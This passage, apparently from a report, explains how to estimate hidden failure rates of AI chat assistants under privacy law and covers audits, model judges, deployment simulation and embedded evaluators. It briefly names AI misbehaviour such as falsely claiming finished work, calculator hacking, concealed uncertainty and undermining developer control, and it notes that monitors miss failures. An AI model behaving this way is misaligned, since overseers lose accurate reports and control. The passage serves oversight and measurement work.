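Rey and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test independence statistically with only two lists. They argue that the lists were independent because the department that collected the hospital data does not usually report side effects. This is a good reason to think one list did not directly influence the other, but it doesn't rule out that some side effects were more likely to be recorded than others.

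Their results show that reporting depended strongly on severity. The injury had reached the most severe grade in 53% of the reported cases, compared with 18% of those found only by the review. Dialysis was also more common among the reported cases, at 28% compared with 7%. Severe injuries were probably also easier to find in the hospital's data, since a patient on dialysis leaves more evidence in the records than one with a brief change in a blood test. If so, the lists were positively dependent and the estimate of 593 is too low.

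The estimate would still be right if the review found mild and severe cases equally well, because only one of the two lists has to catch cases evenly. There is some evidence that the review found injuries that began in hospital and those that began outside it about equally well. Rey and colleagues made separate estimates for the two groups. The reports covered 3.0% of the first group and 10.5% of the second, but the review found 73% and 76%. The two estimates add up to 601, almost the same as the original 593. A comparison by severity would have been more informative, but they don't report one.

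In a sensitivity analysis with an odds ratio of 3, the number of cases on neither list would rise from 139 to about 420, and the total to about 870. The review would then have found only 51% of the cases, and the reports 4.1%. The conclusion that few cases are reported is therefore fairly safe, but the claim that the review found three-quarters of all cases depends heavily on assuming that the two lists are independent.

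False cases on the review's list could have the opposite effect and make the estimate too high. The researchers included injuries for which a drug was only a "possible" cause on their scale, and some of these may have had another cause.

### When one list contains the whole of the other

OpenAI stated in March 2026 that its internal monitor had flagged everything employees had reported. But this could also happen if the monitor and the employees all detected only obvious failures, however many other failures there were. No failures are on the employees' list alone, so Lincoln–Petersen gives an estimate of zero missed failures, and multiplying that by any assumed odds ratio still gives zero.

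In Izmir, all 23 people with confirmed HIV results in the laboratory records had been reported to the health authorities, and Durusoy and Karababa sensibly made no capture-recapture estimate. The authorities were normally notified only of confirmed cases, so people who had never taken a test would be missing from both lists. The number of such people would not affect the overlap between the lists.

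A random audit would find failures that both users and the monitor had missed, but only those that experts recognise. Ge and colleagues build this limit into their definition of a true cancer recurrence as one that a full review under their protocol would identify.

Suppose the invented month contained another 5,000 failures in which the model recommended a drug combination that nobody yet knew was dangerous. Users would not flag them as dangerous, and both the experts and a monitor trained on existing knowledge would pass them. The audit's estimate would still be 50,000 failures, even if experts read all 1,000,000 conversations.

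## Which conversations the privacy rules allow auditors to read

A random audit only works if experts may read every conversation selected. Some will be about private matters, such as a rash or a divorce, and the users who wrote them didn't expect experts to grade them. Privacy law forbids auditors from reading some conversations, and companies have promised users not to allow it for others. Companies could let auditors read some others but would rather not.

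### A lawful reason to read

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, including a chat stored under someone's account. The first condition for an audit is *purpose limitation*, which requires a company to tell people why it collects their data and to use the data later only for compatible purposes. Checking whether a chat service gives good answers is close to the purpose of running one, whereas using the same chats to set insurance premiums is not. A company whose privacy notice mentions quality checks therefore has a good argument that an audit meets this condition.

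*Data minimisation* means using no more data than the purpose requires. Random sampling suits this rule because a few thousand conversations are enough even when the log holds millions. The experts rarely need the user's name or email address.

The company also needs one of six legal grounds. Consent is one, but it limits the sample to people who agree, as it did in the Nairobi clinics. The company is more likely to rely on *legitimate interest*. According to European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut*, it then has to show a lawful, real and precisely stated interest, that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and that the rights of the people concerned don't override it. "Estimating how often the model gives a wrong drug dose" is precise enough to test, but "improving our AI" is probably too vague.

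A regulator could still object that the company didn't need private chats, since public ones exist. Sheahan and Carroll partly answer this objection. When they used the public WildChat conversations to predict how often OpenAI's models misbehave in real use, their predictions were off by a factor of about three on average, and by far more for tasks involving tools.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, accepted in its Opinion 28/2024 that legitimate interest can in principle be a legal basis for deploying AI models. It requires each case to be assessed separately, so a company cannot assume that legitimate interest will cover its audit.

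If a business customer, such as a bank, gives its staff a chat assistant, the customer usually decides what happens to the conversations, and the AI company may use them only on the customer's instructions. The AI company then needs the customer's agreement to audit them, even if it stores the transcripts on its own servers.

### A proposed rule for AI

The EU may soon make legitimate interest easier to claim. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a new GDPR article that would let companies rely on it to develop and operate AI. The member states' governments, meeting in the Council of the EU, moved the provision to an explanatory recital in May 2026 and restored it as an article in September. They agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The proposal isn't law yet, and as of 24 November the talks were still waiting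 for the European Parliament to adopt a position, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

The word "operate" matters for audits because it covers what users type into a finished product. Sources disagree on how much the article would change. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports the campaign group noyb's view that companies would be presumed to have an interest that overrides users' rights. The European Law Blog analysis, which follows the text up to 2 October, gives a more cautious reading in which the three-part test would formally remain, but settling the first part in advance might influence how the other two are judged.

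On that reading, an audit would gain little, because a company can already state a legitimate interest in knowing whether its product gives dangerous advice without much trouble. It would still have to answer the harder questions of whether it needs to read private chats and how well it protects the people in them.

### Health, religion and sexual orientation

The GDPR is stricter about sensitive data, such as information about health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. Legitimate interest isn't enough, so the company needs a separate exception, most obviously the user's explicit consent. There are also exceptions for research and statistics, but they depend on EU or national laws that set their own conditions.

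The stricter rule for sensitive data is a serious obstacle to random sampling, because nobody knows in advance which conversations are sensitive. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, a single sensitive item can bring the whole set under the stricter rule. A company could try to screen out the sensitive conversations first, but its audit would not cover most medical advice.

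The Council's draft contains a new exception for sensitive data in AI, but it wouldn't solve the problem. According to a European Law Blog post, an accompanying recital excludes data that people provide to an AI system once it is in use. This would include a user's message about an HIV test.

In July 2026, the EU passed *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, which amended the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence. A new Article 4a lets providers of high-risk AI systems process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be enough, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act*. This could let a provider check whether a system that screens job applicants treats one ethnic group worse than another. It wouldn't cover a general count of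 wrong answers, because most wrong answers have nothing to do with bias.

### Quality checks in American health care

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) protects only the health records held by health-care providers, insurers and the firms that work for them. So it applies when a hospital gives its doctors an assistant that reads patient notes, but normally not when someone at home describes a rash to ChatGPT.

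HIPAA lets a hospital use patient records without asking each patient if the use is for "health care operations," which include quality assessment and improvement. A hospital can therefore have its own doctors grade a random sample of the assistant's answers. It should show them only the parts of the record they need, although judging a drug recommendation could require most of the patient's history.

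The allowance doesn't cover an audit whose primary purpose is to produce knowledge that applies beyond the hospital. If the hospital mainly wants to inform others how often medical AI assistants fail, the audit is research. It then needs the patients' authorisation or a waiver from a review board, unless the hospital *de-identifies* the records, which means removing the details that point to a particular person. Under HIPAA, the hospital can do this by removing 18 kinds of identifier, including names and most dates, or by having a statistical expert certify that the remaining risk of identifying a patient is very small.

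The company that supplies the assistant has less freedom than the hospital to use the records. It may use them only as its contract and the law permit, so it can audit them for its own product development only if the contract allows that or the data is de-identified.

### How long the text survives

A lawful audit is no use if the company has already deleted the conversations. The GDPR forbids companies to keep personal data longer than they need it, and people can often demand earlier deletion. The exact periods come from the companies' own terms. These were the main ones in late 2025, and companies revise them often:

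| | Consumer chats | Business and developer use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | up to 30 days by default for developers; approved customers can have nothing stored |
| Anthropic | up to five years if the user allows training; otherwise until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | up to 30 days by default for developers; some customers can agree on no storage |
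| Google | 18 months by default, which the user can change; up to three years for chats that human reviewers have read | office customers set their own period; cloud customers can arrange for no storage |

Temporary chats are deleted sooner. OpenAI kept them for up to 30 days and Google for up to three days. These limits conflict with the earlier advice to give users 30 days to complain before drawing the sample. The company could have experts grade these chats within the first few days and keep only the verdict and a coded reference for matching any later complaint. It could not then reread the text if two experts later disagreed.

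Complaints can also affect how long a conversation is kept. Anthropic's five-year retention period applied to chats on which users had given feedback, even if those users had not agreed to training. If an auditor drew the sample a year late, chats with feedback would be more likely to remain than those without, and the auditor would overestimate how likely users are to complain. Auditors should therefore draw the sample before the first deletion deadline.

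Under some business contracts, the provider stores no conversations, so nobody there can sample them later for an audit. The customer may still have its own copy, which it can audit.

A court can override all these periods. In the copyright case discussed below, OpenAI argued that an order to preserve chats conflicted with its retention policies, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*. The judge still issued the order in May 2025, which required OpenAI to keep conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI's duty to save new conversations ended that September.

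### Employees, contractors and outsiders

A company can most easily justify letting its own employees read conversations, provided that only those who need the transcripts can open them. Contractors are the next easiest to justify. Under the GDPR, an outside doctor's grading of chats can count as part of the company's own processing if the doctor follows the company's instructions under a suitable contract. Google has told Gemini users that human reviewers, some of whom work for other firms, may read their chats.

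Anthropic's help pages stated a stricter rule in 2025. By default, its employees could not access a user's conversations unless the user had shared them through feedback or the company needed to enforce its usage policy. Read literally, this rule would let experts see the flagged conversations but few of the unflagged ones, and a random audit needs both. The rule is the company's own promise, and the GDPR doesn't require a rule of this form.

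An independent university team normally needs its own legal ground for using the data, because it decides for itself what to do with them. But coded records can be personal data for the company, which has the key, and not for a recipient who has no realistic means of identifying anyone. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) finds this principle in a judgment of the Court of Justice and in draft guidelines from the Data Protection Board, and the Council wants to write it into the GDPR.

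The principle helps less with chats than it seems to. Replacing an account name with a number doesn't remove identifying details from the messages themselves, such as the writer's job, village and illness. A rheumatologist in a small country might recognise one of her own patients from these. The company would also have to remove identifying details from the text, but an expert may need some of them. For example, a dose can be impossible to judge without the patient's age.

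Regulators have stronger rights to access conversations than researchers do. A European data protection authority can demand the personal data it needs for an investigation, and a company can't refuse merely because it promised users confidentiality in its terms. Authorities have these powers to enforce the law, and they aren't required to use them to estimate how often a chatbot is wrong.

### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations in court

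The largest known release of ChatGPT logs to outsiders came from a lawsuit in which The New York Times, other publishers and many authors accuse OpenAI of using their work without permission. The news organisations wanted experts to analyse ChatGPT's answers, partly to measure how often it failed by making up false statements and attributing them to their outlets.

Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, describes how the sample came about. The publishers asked for 120 million logs and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed instead to search the 20 million and hand over only the conversations involving the publishers' works. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected this in November, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026.

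OpenAI drew the sample at random from conversations dated December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). Business, education and developer accounts were not affected, so any failure rate from the sample would apply only to consumer chats. The sampling rate is less clear, because Lee gives 20 million as 0.5% of OpenAI's logs, which implies a total of 4 billion, but also writes that OpenAI had preserved tens of billions. An auditor would need to know which set of logs was sampled before scaling up any count of failures.

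Judge Wang found that even conversations containing none of the publishers' articles were relevant, because they could show whether ChatGPT competes with those articles. An auditor would also want to read these conversations because a search could have missed a lightly reworded article, which is the same reason lawyers run elusion tests.

Judge Stein accepted that users' privacy interests were sincere but considered them adequately protected, because the sample was a small part of the logs, OpenAI was removing identifying information, and a protective order restricted what the recipients could do with the data. Analytics Insight's *Judge Orders OpenAI to Hand Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* reports that the confidentiality requirements included an "attorneys' eyes only" restriction.

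OpenAI objected that each log was a whole conversation. According to *Un juge fédéral de New York a confirmé une ordonnance*, the company compared reading one to listening to an entire private discussion rather than a five-second excerpt. Another critic, in *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, argues that people can trace large parts of almost any "anonymised" dataset back to individuals with a little work. This is a strong objection to relying on de-identification alone, but the court also relied on the confidentiality rules, which limit who can try to identify people from the logs.

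Judge Stein also noted that users had voluntarily submitted their messages to OpenAI, unlike people whose phones are tapped. But the colleagues, patients and former partners they wrote about did not choose to share their information with OpenAI.

The dispute is now about how OpenAI handled the data. In July 2026, the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting logs and concealing that it had tools to search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. They also claim that the data OpenAI produced was unfit for analysis (Darth Sahara, 2026, *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик*).

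OpenAI denied violating a preservation order or misrepresenting its ability to search. The requested penalties could bar it from relying on the 20 million chats in its defence (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). The court does not appear to have ruled on that request by early November, when the publishers were also still awaiting a decision on the copyright claims (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

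The OpenAI case shows that a company can give outsiders a random, de-identified sample of real conversations under strict conditions. It doesn't give researchers a right of access, because the court's order rests on the rules for evidence in American lawsuits. The court also didn't decide whether OpenAI could lawfully have shared the same chats voluntarily, especially those of European users.

### Duties to monitor

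Some rules push companies to look at real use. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems, such as tools that rank job applicants, must run a *post-market monitoring system*. The Act's definition covers all activities to "collect and review experience gained from the use of AI systems" to spot any need for corrective action (reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

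That wording doesn't require anyone to read transcripts. A provider could collect complaints, error messages and reports from its customers and argue that it had reviewed experience from use. It would then know mostly about the failures people noticed. The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, but a log can record an event without containing the full conversation.

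Providers must also report and investigate serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a similar duty to track and report them. Investigators will often need to read the conversation that led to the incident, but these investigations, too, begin only after somebody has noticed a failure.

The AI Act's monitoring duty doesn't override the GDPR, which Article 2(7) leaves in force apart from a few exceptions, such as the one for detecting bias. The duty makes it easier to argue that an audit serves a legitimate interest, but the provider still has to show that it needs to read the chats, and it needs a GDPR exception to read the sensitive ones.

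These duties also start later than planned. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the July amendments moved the high-risk deadlines to 2027 and 2028. An ordinary chat service isn't high-risk just because people ask it medical questions, so the monitoring duty may never apply to many of the conversations discussed in earlier sections.

### How much access an audit needs

The argument for strict limits starts with the private things people tell chatbots. European Law Blog's *Outed, profiled, and unable to prove it* gives the example of people who don't want their employer to know they use a gay dating app. It warns that records that replace names with codes can still expose these people if another company holds the missing details. Once the GDPR no longer applies to a recipient of the records, the recipient's duties of security and transparency may also end.

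Permission to use chats for one purpose could also lead to permission for others. *The Digital Omnibus*, by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, argues that a special rule for AI could create a presumption that large-scale reuse of data is acceptable. A company that gains access to chats for quality checks may later want them for training or advertising. If users come to expect this, more will delete their chats or withhold details, making audits less reliable.

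The case for giving auditors access is that hidden failures harm users too, and few people outside the company can find them. The company chooses the standard, the graders and the results it publishes, and nobody can check whether a low failure rate comes from a good model or lenient grading.

Most of the privacy objections concern large collections that leave the company's control. An audit would use 2,000 conversations, one ten-thousandth of the number covered by the court order. The experts can read them on the company's computers, with no way to copy anything, and sign the same confidentiality agreements as its staff. These measures don't protect a patient whose doctor is on the panel, so experts should be able to hand back a conversation if they recognise someone in it. Together, these arrangements meet most of the objections. A rule that permitted audits under these conditions and strictly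 controlled other reuse would be easier to defend than one covering AI in general.

### Law, promises and reluctance

Sometimes a company doesn't let experts read its transcripts because the law or a contract forbids it. A European company generally can't have experts read about users' illnesses without explicit consent or another legal exception, and a supplier can't audit a hospital's records if its contract forbids it. Only legislators, users or customers can remove these restrictions.

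Some privacy limits are promises that no law requires a provider to make, such as deleting certain chats after three days or letting staff read only conversations that users have flagged. The provider must keep these promises once it has made them, because American regulators can treat a broken privacy promise as deception and European regulators will ask what users had reason to expect. But it can change the terms for future conversations, for example by telling users that experts may read a small random sample and letting them opt out.

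The remaining obstacle is the labs' reluctance. Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, write that labs usually cannot share conversations with outside researchers because they are private. Yet their own study estimated failure rates from roughly 200,000 or more real ChatGPT conversations per model, de-identified under OpenAI's privacy policy and graded by a model. If OpenAI may analyse those conversations itself, it could probably also hire outside experts to grade a few thousand of them under its supervision, at least where they contain no sensitive data. It also has no reason under privacy law to withhold the results, because a failure rate, a reporting fraction and a sample size do not identify anyone.

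## Estimating failures in conversations nobody may read

Suppose the law, a contract or a promise to users prevents experts from reading 40% of a month's conversations. The experts audit a random sample of the other 60% and find failures in 5% of them. If q is the unknown failure rate in the closed part, then

overall failure rate = 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × q = 3% + 0.4 × q

Since q could be anything from 0% to 100%, the overall rate lies somewhere between 3% and 43%.

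A larger audit of the readable part would hardly narrow this range. With 2,000 transcripts, the 5% estimate is uncertain by about 1 percentage point, which widens the range to between 2.4% and 43.6%. If experts read every transcript they were allowed to, the range would still be 3% to 43%.

Of course, the model is very unlikely to fail in every closed conversation. If the company assumes that the closed part fails at between half and twice the readable rate, q lies between 2.5% and 10% and the overall rate between 4% and 7%. The more conversations are closed, the more the answer depends on this assumption:

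| Share closed | Overall rate with no assumption | Overall rate if the closed part fails at half to twice the readable rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.0% to 6.0% | 5.0% to 5.1% |
| 10% | 4.5% to 14.5% | 4.8% to 5.5% |
| 40% | 3% to 43% | 4% to 7% |
| 80% | 1% to 81% | 3% to 9% |

The company can also calculate how high the failure rate in the closed conversations would have to be to overturn a particular claim. For the overall rate to reach 10%, 17.5% of the closed conversations would have to contain a failure, which is 3.5 times the readable rate. Someone who finds a rate that high implausible can accept that the overall rate is below 10% without settling on a value for q.

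Closed transcripts make the reporting fraction uncertain too. The company can usually count thumbs-downs on conversations it may not read, but it can't check whether they were justified. Suppose users flagged 10,000 of the month's 1,000,000 conversations, and 60% of the flags were justified, both in the conversations the company may read and in those it may not. If the month had between 40,000 and 70,000 failures, users flagged between 9% and 15% of them.

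### Why people who consent may differ

The half-to-twice assumption needs some support, because people's reasons for keeping a conversation private may be related to how often the model fails. Someone with an embarrassing illness may refuse to share a chat about it, and medical questions may be harder for the model than requests for recipes. People who distrust the company may check the model's answers more carefully, so their reporting fraction may also differ.

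The company can correct for differences it can see. Suppose 10% of the readable conversations are medical, and these fail at 14% while the others fail at 4%, which gives the readable rate of 5%. If automatic labels show that 30% of the closed conversations are medical, the company can apply the same two rates to them:

0.3 × 14% + 0.7 × 4% = 7%

The overall rate is then 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 7%, or 5.8%. But this assumes that a medical conversation is equally likely to fail whether or not the user lets experts read it. If the closed medical conversations failed twice as often as the readable ones, the overall rate would be about 7.5%, and nobody could detect the difference from the labels.

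Where users have simply not given permission, the company can ask again. It could pick closed conversations at random and offer each user a small payment to let an expert read only that conversation. Suppose half agree, and 8% of their conversations contain a failure. These conversations represent 20% of all traffic, leaving 20% unknown. The overall rate is then between 4.6% and 24.6%, which is still a wide range but about half the previous one.

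### What de-identification takes out

Even in conversations that experts are allowed to read, de-identification can remove facts they need, such as a patient's age or the country in a tax question.

The missing fact may also be in another conversation. Stamatis and colleagues describe a user of the mental-health chatbot Ash who had explained a private code to it. Shapes and symbols stood for self-harm, and colours showed how close the user was to doing it. When the user later wrote only in the code, Ash's safety classifier didn't trigger. An expert who saw only the later message would probably have missed the danger too.

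Earlier and later conversations can also make a failure look less serious. In one of the three cases where Ash gave no crisis resources, the user had received them seven days earlier and received them again three days later. To know this, a reader must link conversations from the same person, but the more conversations are linked, the easier it is to identify that person.

A transcript that an expert marks "cannot tell" should therefore count as closed. If experts can't judge 5% of the readable conversations in the example, the outcome is unknown for another 3% of all traffic, and the range with no assumption widens by 3 percentage points.

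### Panels of volunteers

A company or a university can recruit people who agree to share their conversations. The experts can then read the full text and ask users what they were using the AI for. The estimated failure rate applies to all users only if the volunteers and the conversations they share are typical.

The students who sent their ChatGPT conversations to Ojewale and colleagues show how far a panel can depart from that. The researchers recruited 26 students through course announcements at one university and offered them a raffle for six $50 gift cards. They asked for interactions "worth reflecting on", whether good or bad, and told the students not to submit sensitive or private conversations. They also encouraged at least one submission a day for two weeks, which would have produced at least 364 reports, but received 206. Twelve of these were unusable because the link to the conversation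 no longer worked.

The choice of conversations affects the estimated failure rate because some kinds fail more often. Students reported failures 2.5 times as often in conversations with several turns as in single exchanges. If they chose longer conversations more often because those seemed more worth reflecting on, the panel's failure rate of 23.1% would be higher than the rate for everything they asked.

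A panel could avoid some of this by collecting all its members' conversations and drawing a random sample. Members could still withhold any conversation, but the researchers would record each one withheld and could calculate a range like the one above. The researchers would still know nothing about the people who refused to join.

Panels are less suitable for measuring the reporting fraction. Someone who has to rate every conversation and describe how it went will probably notice failures that an ordinary user would miss, and may be more willing to report them.

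### Counting failures without showing anyone the text

A model can also read conversations that people are not allowed to read, and release only totals. Anthropic introduced a system called Clio in 2024. In outline, Claude writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out private details, and Clio groups similar descriptions, summarises each group and discards groups that are too small. Staff see the summaries and group sizes, but not the conversations.

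Anthropic built Clio to learn what people use Claude for and to spot misuse, so its groups of conversations don't measure how often Claude fails. But a company could give a model judge the written standard, run it on the conversations nobody may read, and release only the number it marks as failures.

This could narrow the range a great deal. Suppose the judge from the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 96.8%, marks 9% of the closed conversations. The usual correction gives

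(9% − 3.2%) / (80% − 3.2%) ≈ 7.6%

and an overall failure rate of about 6%. The company measured those error rates on readable conversations, though, and nobody can check them on the closed ones. If the judge's sensitivity there is only 60%, the closed part fails at about 10% and the overall rate is 7.1%. If its sensitivity is still 80% but it wrongly marks 5% of sound conversations, the overall rate is 5.1%. The company still has to make an assumption, but one about the judge's mistakes, which it can study on similar readable conversations. I think a range of 5% to 7% reached in this way is easier to defend than 4% to 7% based on a guess about the failure rate itself.

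Totals can still reveal something about individuals. If a company publishes the number of failures in chats about HIV, first with one user's data and then without it, the difference shows whether that user had such a chat. *Differential privacy* prevents this by adding random noise. A calculation is ε-differentially private if adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. For a count, a standard method is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, whose standard deviation is

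√2 × (the most one person can add to the count) / ε

If the company counts at most 20 conversations per user and sets ε to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 28 conversations. That is negligible beside the 36,000 conversations the judge marked in the closed part, but it would hide a failure that occurred only ten times in the month. Discarding small groups, as Clio does, also hides rare failures, so both methods are better suited to common ones.

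Some companies already run automatic checks on text that their staff can't see. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* previews a system called Private Safety Processing for business customers whose prompts and answers the company doesn't keep after processing. The system is designed to find patterns of serious risk across related interactions without giving staff the underlying content. It looks for dangerous use, not wrong answers, but a failure count could work in a similar way if it ran before the company discarded the text and the contract allowed it.

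### Old public conversations with new replies

Outsiders can use public conversations instead of private ones. They take a conversation from WildChat, the collection described earlier, remove the last reply and have a current model write a new one. A model judge then grades the new reply. Before a new model is released, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI use the same procedure with recent private conversations to predict how the model will behave. They call the procedure deployment simulation.

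In June 2026, Sheahan and Carroll tested whether the public version also works. They drew about 100,000 WildChat conversations at random and had OpenAI's o3 and the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies. A judge based on GPT-5 Thinking looked for 11 types of disallowed content, such as help with violence, and 8 types of misalignment, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done. The researchers compared the results with their best estimates of how often the same models failed in real use, which were based on at least about 200,000 conversations per model.

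| What they measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Average error for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | roughly threefold |
| Range containing 95% of predictions | within 1.04 orders of magnitude (about elevenfold) of the real rate |
| Size of errors compared with simulations from a model's own deployment data | 1.86 times larger |
| Correlation between predicted and real rates | 0.65 |
| Average correlation when ranking the models within each kind of failure | 0.57 |

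The real rates varied by a factor of about 10,000, so even a rough method could separate common failures from rare ones. Ranking the models by how often each had a given failure, as in the last row, is a harder test. The correlation of 0.57 shows that the method picked up real differences between models, but with only five models to rank, it would often put two of them in the wrong order.

The predictions were much worse for the six kinds of failure that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools or carries out several steps. The errors were about 37 times larger than for the other 13 kinds. A few extreme misses probably account for much of this gap, because the six make up nearly a third of the 19 kinds, but only about 5% of all predictions were off by more than a factor of 11. The method predicted GPT-5.1's rate of calculator hacking, one of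 the six, fairly well.

WildChat contains little agentic work. In the researchers' sample, about 67% of conversations had two user messages or fewer, and 3% were only a greeting. The method also replaces only the last reply. Older models wrote the earlier ones, so the method can't reproduce a failure that builds up over several of the new model's replies.

For most kinds of failure, though, the results are encouraging for outsiders, who usually can't see the reasoning a model writes before its answer. When the researchers hid this reasoning from the judge, the average error rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, although the error for concealed uncertainty, where a model hides its doubts, roughly tripled.

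Such a prediction is more useful when the failure is rare. If the method predicts that 5% of conversations contain a failure, an elevenfold error in either direction means the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 55%. That range is wider than the 3% to 43% the company could calculate without any assumptions. If the method predicts one failure in 10,000 conversations, the same error gives an upper limit of about one in 900. Without the prediction, the company couldn't rule out a rate above 40%, because 40% of conversations are closed.

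The test also gives some idea of how far volunteered conversations differ from the rest. Sheahan and Carroll had expected WildChat to under-represent sensitive uses because its users agreed to publication. The two sets of conversations were also two or three years apart, so consent alone may account for less than the threefold average error. It could also account for more, if several differences partly cancelled out. If the closed 40% in the example failed at between a third and three times the readable rate, the overall rate would be between 3.7% and 9%. A company that knows nothing else about its closed conversations may therefore need to assume a wider range than half to twice the readable rate.

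The simulated and real rates could agree closely and both be wrong, because a model judge graded both sets. Suppose a failure occurs in 1% of replies in each set, and the judge detects only a fifth of these failures. Both measured rates would be 0.2%, so the prediction would look perfect even though both rates were five times too low.

Simulated replies also have no user flags, so the method can't estimate what share of a model's failures users report.

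Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts. For the 11 models that also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented conversations, the two rankings were almost identical (a correlation of 0.973). The judge was an OpenAI model, so it may have favoured other OpenAI models. A second judge gave nearly the same ranking, but it also came from OpenAI. Researchers can use this method to compare companies that won't share conversations, but they have no real failure rates from the other companies to check the results against.

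### A secure room for outside experts

None of these substitutes lets outside experts grade real replies to ordinary users who didn't know the replies would be studied. Experts can do this in a *secure room*, where they read the sample on the company's computers and take away only their verdicts and totals. This gives the same information as an internal audit, but the company has less influence over the grading.

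The company still controls the list the sample is drawn from. It could leave out a troublesome product, or draw several samples and show the experts the most flattering one. To prevent this, it could give the experts a numbered list of conversation codes and then let them choose the random numbers. It should also tell them how many conversations are missing from the list and why. Even in a secure room, the experts can't read conversations that the law or a contract closes to every human reader, so those remain part of q.

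### What embedded evaluators have been allowed to see

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made a similar-sounding promise to let outside *embedded evaluators* work inside their companies to check how they manage their models' risks. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic said these evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise.

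By the end of November 2026, neither company appeared to have announced that embedded evaluators could read a random sample of users' conversations. The evaluators at Anthropic seem to be barred from users' data.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had started to receive employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, says that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but can't access customer data. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* also lists user data among the things Anthropic's staff may not share with METR. Another Reuters report from the same day, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level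 access to its models*, says that Anthropic can redact customer data from METR's publications. On its own, this leaves open whether METR can see the data, but the two more specific accounts agree that it can't.

This exclusion doesn't necessarily break the September promise. Under Anthropic's 2025 rules, employees couldn't read most users' conversations by default, so employee-level access might not include those conversations.

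METR's first report under this arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined a different question, how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The announcement, as quoted by ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, offers them model checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation and discussions with staff, depending on what each assessment needs. It doesn't mention users' conversations. The training data could include some, because OpenAI trains on some of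 its users' chats, but these wouldn't be a random sample of recent use.

The tasks also point away from ordinary users. OpenAI said the first assessments would focus on models "during training and internal use", as Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes it:

| Group | What it examines at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| METR | misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring |
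| Apollo Research | whether models try to undermine their developers' control in training, tests or internal use |
| Transluce | how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception |
| Goodfire | the internal workings of models during training |

METR's task is the closest to this subject because it includes looking for failures that OpenAI's existing tests and monitors may have missed. METR will have records of what the model did in training and in tests, along with the monitors' records for that run. It could use these to find out how much the monitors miss, but the failures occurred in training, where there are no ordinary users to flag them.

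Several researchers consider the access too narrow even for its stated purpose. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of groups but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise. The pilots are also short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot with a team of six, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one lasting six weeks.

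Embedded evaluators could help measure hidden failures without reading private chats. They could check that the company drew its sample at random, that its experts never saw the user flags, and that the published rate follows from the experts' verdicts. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can publish the limits of its work, including questions it couldn't assess. An evaluator with the same right in an audit of user conversations could publish the share of conversations that nobody was allowed to read, and readers could then calculate the range of possible failure rates.
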